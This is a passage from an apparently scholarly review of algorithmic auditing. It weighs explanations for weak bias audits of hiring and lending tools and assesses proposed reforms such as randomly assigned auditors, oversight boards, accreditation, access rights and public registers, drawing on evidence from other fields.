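Even an honest, experienced auditor with full access and neutral funding might not know what would make a loan model fair. Mittelstadt warns that agreement on broad principles can hide deep political and moral disagreement. Everyone at a bank may favour fairness, but some may mean equal approval rates for each group, and others equal treatment of people who are equally likely to repay. If past default rates differ between groups, a model will usually fail at least one of these tests.

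Lenders use different tests. One lender considered a model low-risk if it didn't worsen the historical differences in default rates between groups. A lender that compared approval rates could find a serious problem in the same model. Measurement is also difficult. Lenders have no accepted way to estimate who is disabled, for example, and it is hard to narrow the gaps for every combination of race and sex at once.

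This may not be the main problem. If it were, auditors should do well on simple questions and badly on vague ones, whoever pays them, but New York's audits often fail on simple questions. Most left out the date when the employer began to use the tool, which auditors can report without a theory of fairness. Similarly, the laboratories in the study of the DNA standard ASB 018 could have stated an acceptable error rate even if experts disagreed about the best one.

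Some lenders used the lack of guidance to justify doing very little, so the confusion about standards may last partly because it suits them. But some of the people Black and colleagues interviewed were eager for regulators to tell them how much performance a lender should give up for a fairer model.

### Whether there is a gap at all

All four explanations assume that practice falls short of an ideal. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, think this picture is misleading. Talk of "bridging the gap" between principles and practice implies that the two are separate, that work proceeds in a straight line from one to the other, and that neither changes much along the way. Ruster and Davis did fieldwork with three start-ups that were reworking both their principles and their practices. They found instead that principles and practices were part of the same work, that this work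 moved back and forth, and that the companies' values changed with time and circumstances.

A researcher looking for gaps between ideals and practice might record a broken promise when a company may only have learned what its customers need. For example, a start-up might promise to explain every automated decision to its customers, find that nobody reads the explanations, and promise a quick review by a person instead. Ruster compares this kind of work to steering a ship, where the person at the helm acts, sees what happens and adjusts.

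Herzog and Blank, in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, object to the same metaphor for a different reason. They think that people who want to bridge the gap to win trust or speed up AI adoption are likely to turn ethics into one more technical task.

These criticisms are useful for the many toolkits that supposedly help companies get from principles to practice, but they are less persuasive about audits. We can't learn much from three start-ups that are already working on their principles about an employer that would rather not be audited. An auditor also needs a standard that stays the same long enough to check conduct against it. If a company can revise its principles whenever its conduct departs from them, it can never fail. Learning may be a good reason to change a voluntary promise, but when an employer hasn't published a legally required audit, there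 is a gap between rule and practice in the ordinary sense.

### What would separate the explanations

Most of these explanations can be true together. Unclear criteria give auditors discretion, and clients have an interest in how auditors use it. If the resulting audits become normal and courts accept them, there is less pressure to clarify the criteria. Inexperience can make these problems worse. But the other explanations conflict with the claim that time alone will fix the problem, because weak audits could also become more entrenched as the field ages.

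Researchers have few studies that could separate the causes. Of the 161 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. People can say in an interview why they think their company tests its models, but they can't show what it would have done under a different law. These observations would be more informative:

| If researchers observed that... | It would support the view that... |
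|---|---|
| Audits improved steadily with no change in law, supervision or payment | The field needs time |
| The same auditors found more problems once a neutral fund paid them | Clients gain from weak audits |
| Courts excused employers because they had an audit, even one with poor results | Forms come to define the rule |
| Independent auditors with full access reached opposite verdicts on the same system | The ideal is unclear |

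Lending may soon provide some of this evidence, because the supervision that drove the lenders' work is disappearing. The CFPB first said it would no longer examine lenders for bias or take action against them on statistical evidence alone. It then removed liability for unjustified unequal results from its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Courts have consistently found that the Act itself still prohibits such results, so lenders haven't lost every reason to test. Black and colleagues did their interviews before the rule changed, so other researchers could interview lenders again and compare the answers.

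If lenders keep testing as thoroughly as before, their programmes have probably matured enough to survive without much supervision. If they close their testing teams, they were testing mainly because they feared regulators. They might also keep the teams and the paperwork but stop looking seriously for fairer models, as Edelman's theory would predict. That would be the hardest change to detect, because lenders don't have to publish their tests.

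## Reforms that researchers recommend and the evidence for them

US lenders test their models largely because examiners check on them, and a lender can neither choose nor pay its examiner. Several proposed reforms would put algorithm auditors in a similar position. Others would give auditors clearer standards or better data, or require someone to act on their findings. Hardly anyone has tested these reforms on algorithm audits, so most of the evidence comes from fields such as accounting, pollution control and food safety.

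| Weakness | Proposed reform | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Companies choose and pay their auditors | An outside body appoints them or pays them from a central fund | Somebody has to finance and run the fund |
| Nobody checks the auditors | An oversight board, training and accreditation | Too few auditors; the industry may capture the accreditor |
| Standards are vague | Minimum tests and limits stated in advance | Auditors may do the minimum and stop thinking |
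| Auditors can't get data | A legal right of access | Leaks of secrets or personal data |
| Results are hard to find | A public register | Companies may look less hard for problems |
| Harms go unreported | Notices to the public and incident reports | The people worst affected may complain least |
| Companies ignore findings | A duty to respond or make repairs | A bad result may be due to chance |
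| Audits overlook affected people | A role for them in audits and standards | Time, money and the risk of a token exercise |

### The pollution trial in Gujarat

Raji, Xu and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. The strongest evidence for this is a randomised trial reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

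The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have yearly environmental audits. The plant chose and paid an auditor, who measured the pollutants in its smoke and waste water and reported to the state regulator. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years on 473 plants. About half of them, picked at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things:

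- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was about 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

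Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk from the regulator.

Raji, Xu and colleagues cite the trial as evidence about the effect of who pays auditors. But the trial changed how auditors were appointed, paid and checked all at once, so its results can't be used to estimate how much a central fund would achieve if companies still picked their auditors and nobody repeated the measurements.

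### Whether the result carries over to AI

In Gujarat, the law set a limit for each pollutant, and a second person with the right instruments could check whether the first had reported truthfully. Few algorithm audits can be checked this way. Two auditors may honestly disagree about whether a social media platform has dealt with risks to elections, and paying them more when they agree might only encourage them to write cautious, similar reports.

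The design would work better for New York's bias audits, because Local Law 144 fixes the formula for impact ratios. A second firm could recalculate the ratios for a random sample of employers. It would need to draw the data from the employers' own records, because recalculating from the first auditor's data would not reveal whether that auditor had left out unfavorable records.

Plants in Gujarat also had a reason to act on accurate reports, because the regulator could punish them. Local Law 144 has no penalty for a bad ratio, so better-paid, randomly assigned auditors might make the published ratios more accurate without making hiring fairer.

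Random assignment also assumes that one auditor can replace another. That may be reasonable for audits that calculate impact ratios, but an expert in hiring software may know very little about medical software, so an appointing body would have to match auditors to systems.

### Who would finance and run a central fund

Two recent proposals would pool the money for assessing general-purpose AI. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, partly because charitable funding is unpredictable. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a single body to provide both funding and accreditation.

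A handful of very rich companies could easily afford such a fund, but a fund for hiring tools would have to collect from thousands of employers and vendors. A flat fee would be hardest on the small ones. The pymetrics audit cost $104,465, which would be a minor expense for a large retailer but might be more than a start-up could pay. Charging by revenue or number of applicants would help, but someone would then have to verify those figures too.

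The people running the fund would also be attractive targets for lobbying. If the largest contributors sat on its board, they could favour lenient auditors without hiring them directly. A public agency would be less exposed to such influence, but it would need staff who could tell good auditors from bad ones.

### What happens when someone inspects the auditors

Desai asked who audits the auditors under the White House accord, and the question applies equally to New York. In American accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has overseen auditors since 2002. Raji, Xu and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI, and the researchers who interviewed New York's auditors suggest the same model.

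There is some evidence that the board's inspections work. One study in Raji, Xu and colleagues' review found that inspections improved the quality of audits by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market. Another found that auditors the board inspected did better work than auditors, mostly of foreign companies, whom it was not allowed to inspect. This comparison is less convincing than a randomised trial, because a country that keeps out American inspectors may differ in other ways that affect its audits.

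Inspection has a practical advantage over a central fund because companies can keep choosing and paying their auditors. An auditor tempted to please a client would have to consider that an inspector might read the file.

An AI oversight board could also stop auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit. Studies from other industries mostly support this. The main objection is that advice pays better than auditing, so some firms might give up auditing instead. However, auditors could still sell advice to companies they don't audit.

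The case for making companies change auditors regularly is weaker. One study of financial audits found few benefits from replacing the partner in charge, but it did find that companies corrected their published accounts more often in the first two years after a change. This suggests that a new partner notices old mistakes.

Oversight can be expensive. A study cited by Raji, Xu and colleagues found that public companies spent an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those rules require much more than an audit, so the figure is a poor estimate of what AI oversight would cost. But it suggests that imposing the whole system of financial oversight on small software vendors would be a mistake.

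It is also unclear whether one board could oversee every kind of AI auditor. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 73 per cent of respondents wanted regulation divided among agencies with expertise in particular fields. A central board could still handle complaints about auditors' conduct and independence, and leave the tests for medical or hiring software to specialists.

### Training and accrediting auditors

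Accreditation usually comes from a non-governmental body that recognises an auditor as competent, while the state issues licences. Raji, Xu and colleagues prefer accreditation because there is substantial evidence that licensing reduces the supply of services and little evidence that it improves them. Several studies found that changes in the licensing rules for American accountants made no meaningful difference to the quality of accountants. Research on dentists and teachers was similarly discouraging or mixed.

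The evidence for training is better. Teams inspecting supply-chain factories found significantly more violations when they had more training. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial then found that training inspectors and having them review each other's work made them more accurate and consistent. AI auditors could try this fairly cheaply by having several people audit the same system separately and discuss why their results differ.

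Raji, Xu and colleagues also surveyed existing audit schemes and found that auditors were accredited in every scheme where the audited company chose and paid them. Accreditation may work partly through the threat of losing it. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can withdraw accreditation from a food auditor who certified a supplier later linked to an outbreak of illness. A similar rule for AI would need a way to detect comparable harm, which is harder when the harm is less visible, as when a hiring tool rejects good candidates.

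Accreditation was one of the least popular ideas in the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, and 75 respondents ranked it last among their regulatory priorities. The researchers still think it is worth considering, but they share the worry that it could become a rubber stamp or exclude journalists and community groups. If only accredited auditors could test AI systems, the *Gender Shades* audit might never have happened. Raji, Xu and colleagues would open accreditation to journalists, law firms and public interest groups. A simpler safeguard is to require accreditation only for audits that satisfy a legal duty and leave everyone else free to investigate.

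The shortage of auditors is a more immediate problem. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US government agency NTIA, reports that demand for responsible AI experts substantially exceeds supply, and describes a supply of qualified auditors as essential to robust evaluation. Strict entry rules could make the shortage worse at first. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) discusses turning AI assurance into a profession, which is difficult partly because the people who would teach newcomers are already scarce.

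An accreditor that depends on fees from the firms it approves also has the same conflict of interest as an auditor, because it loses money by rejecting them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a system in which the government sets safety standards and licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies would opt in to gain trust and legal clarity. Competition might attract more people to the work, but companies would probably look for the most lenient verifier unless the government was willing to take licences away.

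The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. Legal clarity could have this effect if it meant that passing an assessment shielded a company from lawsuits. A weak assessment would then leave an injured person worse off than no assessment.

### ISO/IEC 42006 and the firms that issue certificates

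ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, already sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. An earlier standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out what the system must contain.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, on matters such as what auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. The general standard allows clients to pay for their own certification, but treats this as a potential threat to impartiality. It also forbids certifiers to sell advice on management systems, which is stricter than New York's rule.

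This answers some of the complaints about competence and consulting, but it applies only to governance audits, which a company can pass without anyone measuring how its models treat women. Customers could easily mistake the certificate for an assessment of the company's software, much as readers of HireVue's press release could misread its audit.

Certification also suits large companies best, because they already have compliance departments and can spread the cost over many products. A company with six employees and one hiring tool might learn more from a good test of the tool than from certification.

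### An audit framework with a pass mark

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* addresses the other half of the problem, which is how to judge a particular system. In its "criterion audit", a trained and independent auditor checks whether a system meets public criteria drawn from a law or standard, and publishes the result. The auditor has to be able to say of each criterion, from the evidence, whether the company has met it. The procedure has five steps:

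1. The auditor learns how the system works and which processes are relevant to the law.
2. The company submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, an overall result and a formal opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate stating whether it passed or failed.

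The company may correct factual errors in the report before publication. Having the company run the tests and the auditor verify them also makes auditing many systems affordable.

The framework has 14 criteria for Local Law 144. Eight concern the impact ratios, including how the company chose its data and what it counts as a good outcome for a candidate. Three concern governance. For instance, the company must have somebody accountable for the risk of bias who has enough influence to change the product. The last three require an assessment of risks that the ratios might miss.

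The framework gives an example of why the three parts belong together. A hiring tool may show candidates over several pages, and recruiters may contact mostly those on the first. An auditor who finds this in the risk assessment should tell whoever is checking the ratios, because the bias may not show up in ratios calculated without the page order. New York's law doesn't require any of this extra work.

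*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) points out that few resources for evaluating AI cover both how people build and use a system and what results it produces. The criterion audit is meant to cover both, though it depends heavily on documents the company supplies.

Everyone who wrote the framework worked for a firm that sells these audits, but they acknowledge that little stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass. An auditor that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires therefore takes a business risk. The framework would not solve this without the kind of oversight that financial auditors have.

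It can also be unclear what passing an AI audit means. Financial auditors have four standard types of opinion, including a "disclaimer", which explains why they can't give an opinion. AI auditors have no widely accepted equivalent. BABL AI passed the Eightfold tool despite the missing data, and a disclaimer might have told readers more. Gerchick and colleagues also want auditors to reach a clear conclusion, but they want auditors to follow published guidelines that explain how to get from the numbers to that conclusion.

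### How precise a standard should be

Jin and colleagues draw three recommendations from the standard for DNA software. The people who write a standard should state what each stage of an audit ought to achieve, then check whether someone could comply without achieving it. They should specify who must do what, including the minimum tests and the steps in between. They should also write the standard with people other than its intended users.

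For the DNA standard, this might mean replacing the duty to "consider" a wrong number of contributors with a requirement to run a set number of samples using analysts' real estimates and report every false result. Crime laboratories might find this inconvenient, but Jin and colleagues warn that designing a standard to fit the way its users already work can make it ineffective.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend similar changes for hiring audits. They say auditors should report results at every possible score threshold, because employers rarely choose the median as their cutoff. Auditors should also calculate how far missing data could change each ratio, report results for applicants of unknown race or sex, and look for discrimination connected with disability, pregnancy and age. The extra calculations would take very little work, but the extra comparisons would require employers to ask applicants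 for additional sensitive information.

Evidence from financial auditing is mixed on whether detailed rules improve audits. When Belgium moved towards more rule-based auditing procedures, auditors made fewer errors and became more independent. Raji, Xu and colleagues also cite research suggesting that very detailed standards encourage auditors to tick boxes and neglect the skills they need for unusual cases.

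People in the field are also divided. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 47 per cent wanted regulation to define exactly what an audit involves, and 53 per cent wanted only standards and guidelines. Liz O'Sullivan feared that a loose definition would attract dishonest firms, while Cathy O'Neil feared that the law would define audits too narrowly. A required minimum would address much of O'Sullivan's concern, but it would address O'Neil's only if companies had a reason to do more than the minimum, and New York's employers seldom did more.

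Raji, Xu and colleagues suggest narrowing the question before choosing a test. For example, checking whether an advertising platform breaks a particular part of the Fair Housing Act is more manageable than checking it for bias in general, and a regulator can act on the answer. But an audit tied to existing law will miss harms that the law doesn't yet forbid.

### A legal right to see the evidence

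Raji, Xu and colleagues consider auditors' lack of access the most significant weakness of AI auditing. Every third-party audit scheme they surveyed in other industries gave auditors some information that the public couldn't see, so AI companies can't reasonably argue that trade secrets rule out such access.

Auditors who have access can still miss problems if the company controls that access. One analysis of audits by the accounting firm PwC found that they had missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. A study of 205 English hospitals found that patients rated them cleaner during inspection periods. This is a good reason to make some checks unannounced, which is easier with software than with hospitals if the auditor has a permanent connection to the software.

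Gerchick and colleagues also favour remote access to a model that stays with the company. The US standards agency NIST has used a simpler version for years. Face recognition companies keep their models secret but let the agency test them through an interface. Remote access requires staff to run the connection and carries a risk of leaks. Raji, Xu and colleagues propose revoking the credentials of auditors who sell a company's information or are careless with it.

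The researchers who interviewed New York's auditors recommend that future laws place audit duties on vendors or hiring platforms as well as employers, though a city may lack the jurisdiction to do this. In the survey, 86 per cent of respondents agreed that vendors and their clients share responsibility for bias.

Outside auditors who have no contract with a company need protection from lawsuits more than they need a technical connection to its data. Facebook sent a legal demand to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop that discussed legal safe harbours, which would protect outside evaluators who act in good faith. The objection is that an outsider collecting data from a platform may also collect other users'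 private messages. To address this, a safe harbour could be limited to people who follow set privacy and security rules.

### Public registers and partial secrecy

New York could make its audits much easier to find at little cost. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. They also recommend that employers post their audits at a standard web address in a machine-readable format. The city has a few dozen known reports, so this is perhaps the cheapest reform proposed.

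Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit before they use a covered tool. The employer would still decide whether the tool was covered, so a register of audits would not expose an employer that had wrongly decided the law didn't apply. Identifying such employers would require every employer to declare its hiring tools, including any it considers exempt, and explain why it considers them exempt.

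In the survey, 82 per cent thought disclosure should be compulsory, but they split almost evenly between publishing everything (42 per cent) and publishing only the main figures (39 per cent). O'Neil said that clients wouldn't hire her if she demanded disclosure. A law would solve this problem, because clients couldn't avoid disclosure by hiring another auditor.

Evidence from food safety suggests that expectations should be modest. One study found that food businesses complied better when inspection results became public, but other studies found no effect. A study of restaurant grading in ten places found that grades were inflated and that grading took time inspectors could have spent on serious hazards.

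There are ways to publish less and still keep some pressure on companies. The American accounting board withholds certain criticisms of an audit firm if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. A similar rule for hiring tools might encourage employers to look for bias, since they would have time to remove it before applicants read about it. But applicants rejected by the tool during those 12 months might never learn of the bias, so a regulator would at least need to see the full report.

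### Notices and incident reports

Out of 13 options, Costanza-Chock and colleagues' respondents ranked two just below compulsory audits: telling people when an automated system makes decisions about them, and having a systematic way to report harm. Both might help with New York's shortage of complaints.

Complaints can be good evidence. In one study, complaints about nursing homes predicted how well the homes did at later inspections. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to city helplines about problems such as damaged streets, so a regulator that sent auditors only where complaints were most common could neglect the people who most needed help. Raji, Xu and colleagues recommend a national reporting system that corrects for this underreporting and seeks reports from minorities.

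Notices can also become a nuisance. European online privacy rules led to so many pop-ups that users learned to click them away. A notice telling applicants that a tool ranked their application, with a link to challenge the result, would probably be more useful than another paragraph in a privacy policy.

### Making someone act on the results

Costanza-Chock and colleagues conclude that regulators need ways to ensure that audits lead to changes. Gerchick and colleagues recommend clear penalties and visible enforcement. They also recommend that each report list the people who reviewed the results and describe how the company makes decisions about bias.

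An automatic ban on tools with a ratio below 0.8 would be simple but crude. In the city's example with the group of 17 women, the employer might have had to drop a reasonable tool because of a single applicant. Requiring employers to investigate a low ratio and publish an explanation by a set deadline would be fairer, though some would surely reuse the same explanation every year.

Repeated audits can catch companies that don't fix problems they promised to fix. Facebook said it would stop showing job and housing adverts in discriminatory ways, but later audits found that it was still doing so. A regulator with a small budget might do more good by auditing companies with bad results again than by reading every new report once.

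### A role for the people affected

Costanza-Chock and colleagues want the people most at risk to take part in audits directly. Auditors support this more in principle than in practice, and some have been disappointed by the results. One internal auditor at a social media company had attended many design meetings with "lots of sticky notes" but had never seen them change a model. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, described proper consultation as travelling to meet people and spending time with them, which costs far more than an online form.

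Involving people in writing the standard may cost less than involving them in every audit. Jin and colleagues hope this would also counter laboratories' wish for flexible rules. A defence lawyer, for instance, might have insisted that the DNA standard require a stated error rate.

Good procedure does not guarantee a strong standard. The body that wrote the DNA standard already had to follow national rules on openness, balance and consensus, and the standard was still weak. Outsiders need enough technical help to notice that words like "consider" and "address" require almost nothing, and enough votes to change the standard.

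### Why the reforms depend on each other

Raji, Xu and colleagues caution that they reviewed the evidence for each reform separately, but the reforms' effects may depend on how they are combined. Better access may be useless if the auditor wants to please the client, and an independent auditor can't do much without data. The Gujarat trial is encouraging partly because it combined independence with checks in a state that already had a regulator and legal limits.

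There are too few auditors to introduce all of these reforms everywhere at once. In the survey, 53 per cent of respondents would require audits only for high-stakes systems and 42 per cent for all AI systems. The narrower rule seems more realistic, and it would spare small firms whose software does little harm. But somebody has to decide which systems count as high-stakes, and New York left a similar decision to employers. The Center for Democracy and Technology considers the city's law too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that their own ten recommendations would be enough, and one problem they leave to others is how to define which algorithms a law should cover.
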